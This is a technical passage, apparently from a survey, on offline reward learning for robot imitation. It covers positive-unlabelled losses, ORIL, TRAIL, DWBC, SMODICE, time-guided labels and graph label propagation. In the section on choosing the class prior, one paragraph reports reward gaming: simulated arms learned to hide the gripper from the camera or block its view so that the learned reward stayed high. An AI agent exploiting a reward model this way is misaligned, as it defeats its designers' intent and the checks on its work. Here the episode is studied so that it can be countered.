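Positive-unlabelled learning changes the loss itself, by treating the unlabelled data as a mixture of successes and failures. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, brought it to reward models. The method needs a class prior $\eta$, the fraction of the unlabelled data that is positive. If someone had labelled a set of failures $\mathcal{D}_F$, the classifier could minimise

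$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log R(s)] + (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}[-\log(1-R(s))].$$

The second term, the negative risk, is the average loss on failures multiplied by their share of the data. Nobody has labelled the failures, but the unlabelled average of any quantity is $\eta$ times its average over positives plus $1-\eta$ times its average over failures. Applying this to $-\log(1-R)$ and rearranging gives

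$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}[-\log(1-R)] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log(1-R)].$$

The right-hand side uses only demonstrations and unlabelled data, so the learner can compute it. The best score for a state becomes $\eta\, d_E/d_U$, if this is at most 1. In the example above, where $\eta$ is 0.25, solved states now score $0.25 \times 0.5/0.125 = 1$, so the correction has removed the effect of the false negatives.

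An approaching state still scores 0.25 because the method counts every demonstration timestep as a positive. The score is the probability that the state belongs to a successful episode, whereas the ground-truth reward indicates whether the task is already solved. Removing this error requires information about when success happens, which time-guided labels are meant to provide.

The rewritten negative risk has a practical flaw. A true average loss can't be negative, but this estimate subtracts one average from another, and a network that memorises can make the difference negative. Suppose it scores every demonstration frame 0.99 and every unlabelled frame 0.01. With $\eta = 0.5$, the estimate is $0.01 - 0.5 \times 4.61 = -2.29$. Pushing the demonstration scores still closer to 1 lowers it without limit, so the loss now encourages memorisation. Xu and Denil adopted a remedy from the statistician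 Ryuichi Kiryo and colleagues, which clips the estimate from below:

$$\max\left(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log(1-R)]\right).$$

Here $\beta \geq 0$ allows for random variation between batches. Once the estimate reaches the floor, lowering it further does not reduce the loss. ORIL's published algorithm uses the corrected loss without clipping, so it relies more on augmentation and the data split to prevent memorisation.

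### Choosing the class prior

The data don't include a value for $\eta$, so Xu and Denil tried different values and found that 0.5 worked best on a simulated lifting task. Their classifier classified nearly every episode as a failure when $\eta$ was much lower and as a success when it was much higher.

In the example, if $\eta$ is 0.1 instead of the correct 0.25, solved states score only 0.4 and approaching states 0.1. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the prior implies more solved timesteps than the unlabelled data contain. The classifier can then score solved states 0.9999 and approaching states 0.99, which makes the estimated negative risk zero and the total loss almost zero. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the estimate never falls below zero.

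Searching for a prior offline is also hard. Xu and Denil judged each value by the scores on known failures and by the policy's performance in the simulator, and a team with only a logged dataset can measure neither. Żołna and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5 for every task. They put the share of successful episodes in their manipulation data at about 25%, which would make 0.5 about twice the true share. But they also say that each successful episode had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration. At a 25% success rate, that would give about 125 demonstrations per task, and they list between 161 and 298. The real share of successes may therefore have been higher, perhaps between 32% and 60%.

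A learner that needs only a ranking of states can avoid the problem. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn et al., 2026) shows that states rank in the same order whether their frequency in the demonstrations is compared with their frequency in the unlabelled data or in the failures alone. The prior changes only the cut-off between good and bad states. However, a critic sums rewards over time, so it needs sensible reward values as well as the right order.

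Xu and Denil tested the correction online, in simulation, with 50 to 200 demonstrations from a trained policy. On lifting, it brought the arm close to the demonstrator's performance, while GAIL with the ordinary loss fell short. As the agent improved, the ordinary classifier gradually stopped classifying new demonstrations as successes, while the corrected one continued to do so.

They used the same loss to counter reward delusions. The positives were states with reward labels, and the unlabelled data were the agent's own experience. The classifier estimated where the reward model was reliable, and the agent received zero reward everywhere else. Without this check, one simulated arm learned to drop the object and keep its gripper out of the camera's view, and another blocked the camera's view of the blocks. The check reduced the predicted reward to zero as soon as the gripper left the picture.

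### Hiding the source of a recording

A classifier can also separate demonstrations from other recordings by details that have nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues saw this when they added two irrelevant blocks to the lifting task. The classifier learned the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations, so it could identify a demonstration before the arm had moved. General regularisation couldn't solve this, because the classifier needs the blocks' positions to detect whether the arm has lifted one.

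Their method, Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), makes use of the fact that the first frames of an episode show almost no progress on the task. If the classifier can tell early demonstration frames from early frames of other episodes, it must be using irrelevant details. ORIL's offline version of TRAIL compares the average scores of the two groups and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_E, \mathcal{D}_U) - \mathbf{1}\!\left[\bar R(\mathcal{D}'_E) > \bar R(\mathcal{D}'_U)\right] \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}'_E, \mathcal{D}'_U),$$

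where $\mathcal{D}'_E$ and $\mathcal{D}'_U$ contain the first ten timesteps of each episode and $\bar R$ is an average score. The bracket equals 1 when the early demonstration frames score higher, and 0 otherwise. While it is 1, the minus sign trains the classifier to get worse at separating the early frames.

In the original online experiments, TRAIL scored about 180 of a possible 200 on lifting with the extra blocks, but only about 30 without the early-frame constraint. Without image augmentation, these scores fell to about 10 and 5, so TRAIL still needed augmentation. The constraint worked well with anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames.

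TRAIL wouldn't change the score of 0.5 for approaching states in the example, since those states are equally common in both datasets. It helps with false negatives indirectly, because a classifier that can't identify a demonstration by its background has to give similar scores to demonstrated and unlabelled successes. The method assumes that demonstrations and unlabelled episodes start alike. If the demonstrations began with the object already in the gripper, the early frames would differ in a way that matters to the task, and TRAIL would train the classifier to ignore that difference.

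### What ORIL achieved

Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on two groups of simulated tasks. In the four manipulation tasks, the Jaco arm worked from small camera images. Each of these tasks had 8,000 episodes, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. The other nine tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark of simulated bodies that walk, swim or handle objects. Their datasets had 40 to 3,000 episodes and 1 to 53 demonstrations, which the researchers drew at random from the top fifth of episodes by hidden return.

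ORIL's returns were about 20% to 100% higher than those of behavioural cloning on manipulation tasks. The lower figure better describes the two tasks below, where ORIL beat the better version of cloning by 18% and 22%. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Source of the rewards | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Flat labels | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier with augmentation and data split | 173 | 232 |
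| The same, with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| The same, with the positive-unlabelled correction | 214 | 257 |
| Ground-truth reward | 312 | 300 |

On sliding, most of the gain comes from replacing flat labels with a regularised classifier. Both remedies add to this gain, and they differ by no more than the variation across the three training runs. But on stacking, adding TRAIL gave a worse result than general regularisation alone. ORIL uses the positive-unlabelled correction by default because that version did best overall. That version reached only 69% of the ground-truth return on sliding, compared with 86% on stacking.

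Returns also depended on the offline RL algorithm. D4PG, which lacks CRR's filter on recorded actions, achieved returns close to zero with a learned reward, although it had worked on Cabi and colleagues' varied robot data.

On the control suite, ORIL did better than both versions of cloning on five of the nine tasks and about as well as cloning everything on three. It did worse than cloning everything on the remaining task, in which a simulated manipulator inserts a peg. Cloning only the demonstrations usually scored below 200 out of 1,000. Its scores rose when the researchers used a quarter or all of the top episodes as demonstrations, but they stayed below ORIL's, which barely changed even with ten times as many demonstrations.

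Cloning everything gained less than ORIL from extra unlabelled data and sometimes got worse. The researchers also doubled four of the datasets by adding episodes from poor policies. On a walking task, ORIL's score went from 829 to 836, while the score for cloning everything fell from 396 to 248. But ORIL's score fell 13% on a swimming task and 27% on a humanoid running task. The added failures also lowered the true class prior, while $\eta$ stayed at 0.5. This mismatch may have contributed to ORIL's losses, but the experiment didn't test its effect separately.

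### Harder tests by other groups

ORIL did less well in later comparisons. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, ran it on 36 simulated datasets for locomotion and for a robot hand. In 24 of them, most of the unlabelled episodes came from random or very poor policies, and expert episodes made up less than 10%. Cloning only the demonstrations beat ORIL on 19 of these 24. ORIL beat cloning on 11 of the other 12, where the unlabelled episodes covered a range of skill.

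Xu and colleagues conclude that offline RL can't learn well from low-quality data. Poor coverage is a plausible explanation, since almost none of the unlabelled episodes show useful behaviour. The reward model may also have done worse, because the proportion of successes among them is far below the class prior of 0.5.

In *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) also found ORIL unstable. It failed to learn on some of their six main tasks. On a maze task it beat their own method, but its performance collapsed when they made the unlabelled data more diverse. They also replaced the demonstrations with examples of solved states only, which removes the false positives, but ORIL still made no progress on most tasks. They paired ORIL's reward model with an offline RL algorithm other than CRR, so these failures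 are not all evidence against the original system.

### Weighting recorded actions

Learning a critic from predicted rewards may be fragile, and one alternative is to use the classifier to decide which recorded actions to copy. Xu and colleagues' discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) trains a classifier $d$ with the positive-unlabelled loss and copies each unlabelled action with weight $1/(1-d)$. They keep $d$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights range from about 1.1 to 10, which gives every action some influence and the most promising action nine times as much as the least promising.

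The classifier also receives the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. This helps when the demonstrations and the useful unlabelled data cover different parts of a task. For example, the demonstrations might contain mainly the ends of expert episodes, and the unlabelled data the beginnings. Those beginnings look nothing like the demonstrations, but a partly trained policy may already give high probability to the expert's actions there, which helps the classifier recognise them as expert behaviour.

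DWBC had the highest score of six methods on 27 of the 36 datasets. It beat ORIL on nearly all of the 24 datasets dominated by poor behaviour, but on only seven of the 12 with mixed skill. It trained in 1 hour 44 minutes, compared with 8 hours 40 minutes for ORIL. The classifier could also rank policies without running them. In each of three environments, its ranking of nine policies agreed with their true returns for almost every pair.

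Another family of methods keeps some of the critic's ability to look ahead. In 2022, Kim, Seo and colleagues, in *DemoDICE*, trained a policy to visit states and actions as often as the demonstrator does, with a penalty for departing from the dataset as a whole. The method of Ma and colleagues, SMODICE, compares only states, so it can use demonstrations with no recorded actions. It has three stages:

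1. Train a classifier and use it to compute a reward $\hat r(s) = \log(d_E(s)/d_U(s))$.
2. Fit a value function $V$, which estimates how good it is to be in a state.
3. Clone the logged actions with weights that, in one version of the method, equal $\exp(\hat r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) - 1)$.

In the running example, this reward is $\log 4 = 1.39$ for solved states and strongly negative for failing ones. The classifier is the same, but taking the logarithm gives approaching states a reward of 0, which matches the ground truth. The value function then favours an approach that leads to success over an equally familiar one that leads to failure. On a navigation task, SMODICE gave its highest weights to actions near the start of the correct path, where a mistake is more likely to stop the agent from reaching its goal.

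No weighting scheme is best for every dataset. Xu and colleagues found that DemoDICE worked well on some datasets with random behaviour but scored close to zero on most of the mixed ones, which they attributed to its penalty for deviating from the data. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) compared DWBC and DemoDICE on noisy expert data and on the full training history of an agent, and found that each method did well on only one of the two.

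### How far resemblance can go

More basically, even exact resemblance weights give no way to improve on the demonstrator. If the weight is exactly $d_E/d_U$, the weighted unlabelled data has the same distribution as the demonstrations, so cloning it reduces errors from scarce data just as cloning a larger set of demonstrations would. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) adds that such weights waste good actions in states the demonstrator never visited. It proposes weighting actions by how much they would improve the current policy, which brings back something close to a critic.

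Estimating the ratio is difficult when demonstrations are scarce. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, trained classifiers on small sets of demonstrations against a million other samples and found that the usual loss gave unstable results. They stabilised the classifier by pulling it towards a separate estimate of the ratio, built from clusters of similar states and from two policies, one cloned from each dataset.

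Other recent methods change what people have to supply. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adds demonstrations of undesirable behaviour. For comparison, it also extends DWBC with a second positive-unlabelled classifier for the bad examples and subtracts the second classifier's score from the first's. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) needs no designated experts. It learns to score demonstrators of unknown skill by alternating rounds of self-training, but then refines the result online.

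Seo and colleagues use two sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow and the other fast but possibly unsafe. They train a classifier for each set against the same unlabelled data. The score from the fast demonstrations serves as a reward, while the score from the safe ones limits which actions the policy may take. The policy doesn't have to take those actions as often as the safe demonstrator did, because copying that demonstrator too closely would make it slow. They trained the method on human demonstrations of driving a real mobile robot, and it did substantially better than the methods they compared it with.

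## Finding the moment of success within an episode

Even with the positive-unlabelled correction, a reward model counts every timestep of a demonstration as a success, because an episode label doesn't include when the arm solved the task. Konyushkova and colleagues tried two remedies on a simulated arm. One is to guess the moment of success from its position in the episode and then refine the guess. The other is to have people mark it by hand in far fewer episodes.

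### One label for hundreds of timesteps

Machine learning researchers call this a multiple-instance problem. The data comes in bags, each bag contains many instances, and only the bags have labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the standard assumption, which is that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is:

$$y(B) = \max\{y(x_1), \dots, y(x_n)\}.$$

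Here the bag is an episode, the instances are its timesteps, and a positive label means success.

A direct approach is to train a network to score every timestep, take the highest score as the score of the whole episode, and compare that with the episode's label. Jia and colleagues tried this on the written reasoning of language models, using labels for whether the final answer was right to try to find the first wrong step. Their model produced meaningful scores only at the last step. Because that step, read together with everything before it, was enough to predict the label, the model could fit the labels without scoring earlier steps meaningfully. Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favours high-scoring steps but gives every step some influence. Relying on the last step would probably do less harm on robot video, because the last frame of a successful episode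 usually shows the finished task.

Ordinary multiple-instance methods also depend on negative bags, in which every instance is known to be negative. Robot logs have none, because no unlabelled episode is known to have failed. Konyushkova and colleagues therefore had to make assumptions about both the labelled and the unlabelled episodes.

A label that gives the total reward of an episode is more informative than "success", because a total of 20 shows how many timesteps were solved, though not which ones. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learned from such totals. They studied rewards that depend on earlier events, such as a reward for treasure that counts only if the agent has already collected a key. A model that scores each state separately can't represent this, so they used networks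 with a memory. Konyushkova and colleagues' reward models score each state separately, which suits tasks where the camera shows whether the job is done.

### A shared cut-off

Their first method, time-guided reward (TGR), keeps the zeros for unlabelled data and changes only the labels in demonstrations. All demonstrations share one cut-off, $t_0$. Timesteps up to $t_0$ get a synthetic label of 0 and later ones get 1. The loss is

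$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E:\, t \le t_0}[-\log(1-R(s_t))] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E:\, t > t_0}[-\log R(s_t)] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1-R(s_t))].$$

It penalises low scores on late demonstration states, and high scores on early demonstration states and unlabelled ones. Let $d_{\text{late}}$, $d_{\text{early}}$ and $d_U$ be the shares of these three groups that a given state makes up. The calculation that gave the best score for flat labels now gives

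$$R^*(s) = \frac{d_{\text{late}}(s)}{d_{\text{late}}(s) + d_{\text{early}}(s) + d_U(s)}.$$

In the flat-label example, the arm approaches the object during the first half of every demonstration and the task is solved throughout the second half, so the correct cut-off is the midpoint.

| Kind of state | Flat labels | Cut-off halfway | Cut-off a quarter through | Cut-off three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
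| Approaching | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Solved | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Failing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the right cut-off, solving the task raises the reward by 0.89 instead of 0.3. Both misplaced cut-offs in the table do less well but still beat flat labels. If the cut-off comes too early, some states from the approach are labelled 1, but many similar states elsewhere in the data are labelled 0. The classifier averages over them, which limits the effect of the wrong labels unless the network memorises individual frames.

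The method assumes that success comes late, and at about the same time in every demonstration. Success did come late in these recordings, because each episode stopped either 20 timesteps after the arm solved the task or at timestep 400. The assumption that the timing was similar is doubtful. If $t_0$ is 150, a demonstration solved at timestep 150 gets 20 ones, all correct. One solved at timestep 300 gets 170 ones, of which 150 are wrong. One solved at timestep 100 ends at timestep 120, so it gets no ones and the classifier treats it as a failure.

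Counting back from the end would have been far more accurate here, because in a demonstration that ended early, the last 20 timesteps are the ones where the task is already solved. *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (2020) uses a similar rule for recordings without rewards, giving a large constant reward to the final timestep and a small one to every other timestep. That system tolerated recordings of mediocre behaviour, plausibly because the robot kept collecting its own experience, which could correct wrong rewards in a way that isn't available to an offline learner.

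An end-based rule would depend even more on when the recording stopped, which varies between datasets. On the same four tasks, Żołna and colleagues counted an episode as successful if at least half of its timesteps were rewarded. An episode that stops 20 timesteps after success can meet that standard only if it lasts 40 timesteps or fewer. The two teams must therefore have used different recordings or trimmed them differently, so their returns aren't directly comparable. If a camera keeps running long after the task is done, a late cut-off may label many of the timesteps after success as failures.

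### Two models that label each other's data

The refined version, TGR-i, uses the time-guided labels only as a starting point:

1. Divide the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes at random into two halves, A and B, each with some of both.
2. Train one classifier on half A and another on half B, using the time-guided labels.
3. Score every timestep in B with the classifier from A, and every timestep in A with the classifier from B.
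4. Train two new classifiers with these scores as the labels, and repeat from step 3.

The new labels are soft, meaning that they can take any value between 0 and 1. For half A, the loss in round $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}^A}\left[-R^B_{i-1}(s)\log R^A_i(s) - (1-R^B_{i-1}(s))\log(1-R^A_i(s))\right],$$

and the loss for half B is the same with the letters exchanged.

Four episodes of six timesteps are enough to follow one round by hand. Let the cut-off be 3, and suppose each classifier recognises four kinds of state and scores each kind with the average of its labels. (This counts all timesteps equally, which the published loss doesn't.)

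| Episode | What happens | Time-guided labels | Labels after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: demonstration, half A | reach, reach, lift, lift, solved, solved | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2: unlabelled, half A | reach, reach, lift, miss, miss, miss | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3: demonstration, half B | reach, lift, solved, solved, solved, solved | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0.33, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
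| 4: unlabelled, half B | reach, reach, miss, lift, solved, solved | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.33, 1, 1 |

Four of the original labels are wrong. Episode 1 has a 1 for lifting, episode 3 has a 0 for its first solved timestep, and episode 4 is a success that nobody labelled, so both of its solved timesteps have a 0.

In half A, lifting appears three times with the labels 0, 1 and 0, so classifier A scores lifting 0.33. It scores solved states 1. In half B, lifting is always labelled 0, while the six solved timesteps have three ones and three zeros, so classifier B scores lifting 0 and solved states 0.5. After each classifier relabels the other half, lifting in episode 1 no longer has a false reward, and the hidden success in episode 4 has full reward. The total error across the 24 labels falls from 4 to about 1.7, although some correct labels, such as those for the solved timesteps of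 episode 1, become less accurate.

### Why the split matters

Real networks can often tell individual frames apart. If one network trained on all four episodes and memorised them, it would reproduce the labels it was given, including the 1 for lifting, and retraining it on its own output would change nothing. The split prevents this because each classifier labels only episodes it has not trained on.

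Konyushkova and colleagues took this idea from work on photographs. Cinbis, Verbeek and Schmid (2015), in *Weakly Supervised Object Localization with Multi-fold Multiple Instance Learning*, trained detectors to locate an object in a picture, given only that the picture contains one. The usual method alternates between training the detector on its current guesses and using it to improve them. When Cinbis and colleagues described image regions with very detailed features, the detector kept selecting the regions it had trained on, however wrong they were, and tuning the regularisation didn't solve the problem. They then divided the pictures into ten parts and searched each part with a detector trained on the other nine. With their richest features, the proportion of training pictures with a correct location rose from 34% to 47%. Using two parts, as TGR-i does, helped less than using ten because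 each detector had less training data.

The procedure also borrows from two older methods: self-training, in which a model is trained further using its own predictions as labels, and co-training, in which two models label data for each other. The original version of co-training divides the features between the models, for example by giving one the text of a web page and the other the links to it. TGR-i instead divides the episodes between its two classifiers, which use the same kind of input.

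### When self-training reinforces an error

The split can't remove an error that both halves share. If the arm hovered over its target for a while after the cut-off in nearly every demonstration, both classifiers would learn to reward hovering, and each would give the other labels that reward it. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how training on wrong predictions makes a network more confident in them and harder to correct. It also reports that soft labels worked better than hard labels, which would round a doubtful score of 0.6 up to 1.

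Arazo and colleagues also blended pairs of images together with their labels, which reduced the error rate of plain self-training from 11.4% to 7.2% in a standard image-classification test with 4,000 human labels. With only 500 human labels, blending alone left the error at 32%, so they made sure every training batch contained a minimum number of human-labelled images. TGR-i has no such safeguard. After the first exchange, even the demonstrations get their labels from the other classifier, and nothing in the loss requires a demonstration to contain a success.

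Repeating the exchange also has limited benefit. The loss for half A is lowest when the new classifier gives every state in A the same score that the old classifier B gave it. Two classifiers that fit their labels perfectly would therefore swap scores in every round. In the example, the next classifier A would score lifting 0 and solved states 0.5, and the next classifier B would score them 0.33 and 1. Any gain after the first exchange must come from networks that fit imperfectly and smooth out the differences between similar frames.

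### Labelling the timesteps of a few demonstrations

If someone marks the reward at every timestep of the demonstrations, no assumption about timing is needed. The simplest method, which Konyushkova and colleagues call sup-demo, fits the classifier to those labels alone. With $\bar r_t$ as the label at time $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(\mathcal{D}_E) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[\ell_t], \qquad \ell_t = \begin{cases} -\log R(s_t) & \text{if } \bar r_t = 1 \\ -\log(1-R(s_t)) & \text{if } \bar r_t = 0. \end{cases}$$

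The labels are all correct, but they come only from successful episodes. The zeros cover only the stages before success, so the model may give high rewards to misses and drops.

The second method, sup-and-flat, adds the unlabelled data with a flat label of 0:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(\mathcal{D}_E) + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1-R(s_t))].$$

In the running example, this gives approaching and failing states a score of 0 and solved states a score of 0.8. The hidden successes lower the score for solved states but can't change the order, because only solved states ever have positive labels. Multiplying all the rewards in a task by 0.8 doesn't change which policy is best.

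The zeros can do harm when success looks different across episodes. Suppose the object can end up on the left or on the right. Left-hand successes make up 40% of the labelled timesteps and 5% of the unlabelled ones, while right-hand successes make up 10% and 7.5%. The best scores are then 0.89 for the left and 0.57 for the right, so ending on the left earns the policy more reward although both outcomes are equally good. With 20 labelled episodes, such imbalances could easily arise by chance.

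### The experiment

Konyushkova and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated Jaco arm working in a basket 20 centimetres square. The four tasks were putting an object into a box, insertion, sliding, and stacking a toy banana. The policy received two 64-by-64-pixel camera images, one from the front and one from the hand, along with readings from the arm. It set the speeds of six arm joints and three hand joints.

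The researchers generated about 8,000 episodes for each task using the procedure of Wang and colleagues, which takes episodes from three training runs of an RL agent that had human demonstrations to learn from. The "demonstrations" in the experiment were therefore the agent's successful episodes rather than recordings of a person. Half of the episodes were available for training the reward models, and the researchers trained the policies on the full set with CRR, using three random seeds.

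All the labels came from the simulator's hidden reward. A successful episode had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration for the methods that use episode labels, and a 1 in 128 chance for those that use timestep labels.

| Task | Demonstrations with episode labels only | Demonstrations with timestep labels |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 181 | 28 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 |
| Sliding | 206 | 19 |
| Stacking a banana | 371 | 47 |

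These counts also give a rough idea of how good the data was. At one demonstration per 16 successes, the 371 stacking demonstrations imply about 5,900 successes among the 8,000 stacking episodes, or 74%. The same calculation gives 36% to 41% for the other tasks. So most of the stacking episodes labeled with flat zeros had succeeded. But each recording stopped soon after success, so the zeros were wrong for few timesteps. If a successful episode lasts 200 timesteps, only a tenth of it shows the solved task.

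### Results

Behavioural cloning reached one third to two thirds of the ground-truth score. Using flat labels directly as rewards, as SQIL does, worked well on the box task but did worse than cloning on insertion and sliding. ORIL's classifier clearly improved on cloning. TGR-i did better still and was among the best methods on all four tasks, coming close to the ground-truth score on several.

The method is among the best but does not win on every task, and its lead over ORIL is less certain than its lead over behavior cloning. The researchers trained many reward models per method and used 59 to 101 extra annotated episodes per task to select among them and to set $t_0$. The published curves show the best of the selected models. A team that had to commit to one model before running any policy might do worse.

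Refinement mainly made the choice of settings matter less. Konyushkova and colleagues followed six TGR models with different settings through the rounds of refinement, and the weaker policies improved while the best changed little. This is useful offline, where a team can't run every candidate on the robot to find out which are good. The pattern also fits the mathematics of the exchange, in which a pair of classifiers that is already accurate gains little from another round.

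With timestep labels, the unlabelled data made a large difference. Sup-and-flat came close to the ground-truth score on every task, using only 16 to 47 labelled episodes. With the same labels, sup-demo matched it on only one task and did no better than cloning on some others.

The researchers then gave both methods two, four and eight times as many labelled episodes. Sup-demo improved substantially but seldom did as well as sup-and-flat. Even with eight times as many, or 128 to 376 per task, the correct labels usually couldn't make up for the missing examples of failure. Sup-and-flat did about equally well with every amount, so a few dozen labelled episodes were evidently enough to show what success looks like in a small simulated basket. A real workplace with changing light and unfamiliar objects might require more.

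### What the rule of thumb leaves out

Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that a team with 200 to 300 demonstrations doesn't need timestep labels, while a team with only 20 to 50 can compensate by adding such labels. This conclusion is based on the number of episodes, not the amount of human work.

The time a real team would need depends on where the demonstrations come from. Suppose they are already in the logs, 40% of logged episodes succeed, and a person needs five seconds to judge each one. Finding 250 successes means checking about 625 episodes, which takes 52 minutes. Finding 35 takes about 7 minutes, and labelling their timesteps at a minute each brings the total to 42 minutes, so the two options take about the same time. But if a person has to record every demonstration by remote control, at a minute each, the larger set takes more than four hours, while the smaller one takes 70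 minutes including the timestep labels. Labelling would be faster still where success happens once and lasts, because the annotator only has to mark when it begins.

The annotated validation episodes further complicate the comparison. They outnumbered the labelled episodes that sup-and-flat trained on, and TGR-i used them too, so both methods required more annotation than their training sets contained.

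The experiment also varied only the number of timestep-labelled episodes, not the number of demonstrations given to TGR-i, so TGR-i may need fewer than 200 demonstrations. Since the simulator never labelled a failure as a success, the experiment couldn't test how annotators' mistakes affect each method. If a failed demonstration is included, TGR rewards every timestep after the cut-off. Someone labelling its timesteps would probably notice that the task was never solved and label them all zero.

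### Tests on other tasks

Later comparisons by other groups show where these labelling rules fail. *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested a baseline called time-guided reward on 41 simulated manipulation tasks from Meta-World. As described, this baseline is sup-and-flat, with timestep labels on some data and zeros on the rest. It had a higher return than behaviour cloning on all the data in 35 of the tasks, and it beat every other method tested on two simple reaching tasks.

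It did badly on several tasks that require a sequence of steps. On a hand-insertion task, its return was 443, while Qu and colleagues' own method, which infers rewards from similar states, reached 4,016. On a basketball task, it scored 978, compared with 3,019 for behavior cloning on all the data. Qu and colleagues explain that the zero labels leave the intermediate steps without accurate rewards. Meta-World gives partial credit for progress, so a label of 0 is wrong for many more timesteps there than on the Jaco tasks, where only the solved state is rewarded.

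*Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) introduces a method that did better than TGR and ORIL on three simulated locomotion tasks. The method keeps revising the reward as the policy changes, using a learned model of the environment to predict which states the policy would visit. The comparison puts TGR at a particular disadvantage because a running robot has no moment of success. The robot earns reward from its first good strides, so any cut-off labels good running as failure.

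Timing is still useful when combined with other evidence. *Event2Reward* uses temporal labels on demonstrations to set the reward's numerical scale. It constrains local changes in the reward with comparisons between moments, drawn from annotated events in successful, suboptimal and failed runs. On 40 simulated tasks and six real-robot tasks, policies trained with these rewards succeeded more often for the same amount of training. Experiments that separated the two sources of information supported using both.

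## Inferring rewards from similar states and other tasks

Flat labels give every unlabelled timestep a reward of 0, even if it looks almost the same as a labelled one. Other methods extend known rewards to similar states. Some compare states within one dataset, while others train a model on many old tasks to recognise progress on a new one. They all assume that states that look alike deserve similar rewards, but this assumption fails when a robot almost succeeds.

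### Spreading labels through a graph

Qu and colleagues treat each state-action pair in the logged dataset as a node in a graph, with strong connections between similar nodes. A minority of nodes have known rewards. The method estimates the remaining rewards by repeatedly replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbors' rewards until the values stop changing. On hand insertion, it did much better than time-guided labels.

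To compare two nodes, the method splits states and actions into parts, such as torso height, joint angles and motor torques, and measures the distance between the nodes on each part. A learned function combines these distances into one number, $f_{ij}$, and the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$ is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-f_{ij})}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-f_{ik})}.$$

The weights each node gives to the others sum to 1. Training adjusts the function so that each labelled node's reward can be predicted as accurately as possible from the rewards of the other labelled nodes. If torso height affects the reward more than the angle of one elbow, the function can learn to give more importance to height.

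Let $R_L$ be the known rewards and $R_U$ the unknown ones. $W_{UL}$ contains the weights that unlabelled nodes give to labelled nodes, and $W_{UU}$ the weights they give to each other. The propagation rule is

$$R_U \leftarrow W_{UU} R_U + W_{UL} R_L,$$

and repeating it leads to the fixed point

$$R_U = (I - W_{UU})^{-1} W_{UL} R_L.$$

For example, suppose a graph has three nodes. In node A, a green block rests on a red one, and the reward is 1. In node C, the green block lies in the basket, and the reward is 0. In node B, which has no label, the gripper holds the green block just above the red one. If $f$ is 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C, the weight of A is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-2}) = 0.73$ and the weight of C is 0.27. The reward of B is then $0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 0 = 0.73$. This value doesn't change after the first update because the rewards of A and C are fixed.

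Now suppose that nobody has labelled C. Node C gives a weight of 0.27 to A and 0.73 to B, so B and C depend on each other. If both start at 0, the rule gives these values:

| Round | B: block held above | C: block in the basket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 |

The block in the basket gets full reward because the only label in the graph is a success. Distance slows the spread of a label but doesn't reduce its final value. The method therefore needs labelled failures as well as successes.

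Each inferred reward converges to a weighted average of the labeled rewards, so it can't lie outside their range. An appendix to the paper states that inferred rewards can exceed the largest label, but its illustration varies $I - W_{UU}$ and $W_{UL}$ independently, which isn't possible when each node's weights sum to 1.

Qu and colleagues used the simulator's rewards to label a random 10% to 20% of the one or two million pairs in each dataset, or at least 100,000 pairs per task. Annotators in the car-racing game took 1.66 seconds to label each timestep, and they only chose between three categories instead of giving a number. At that rate, a person would need about 46 hours to label 100,000 pairs.

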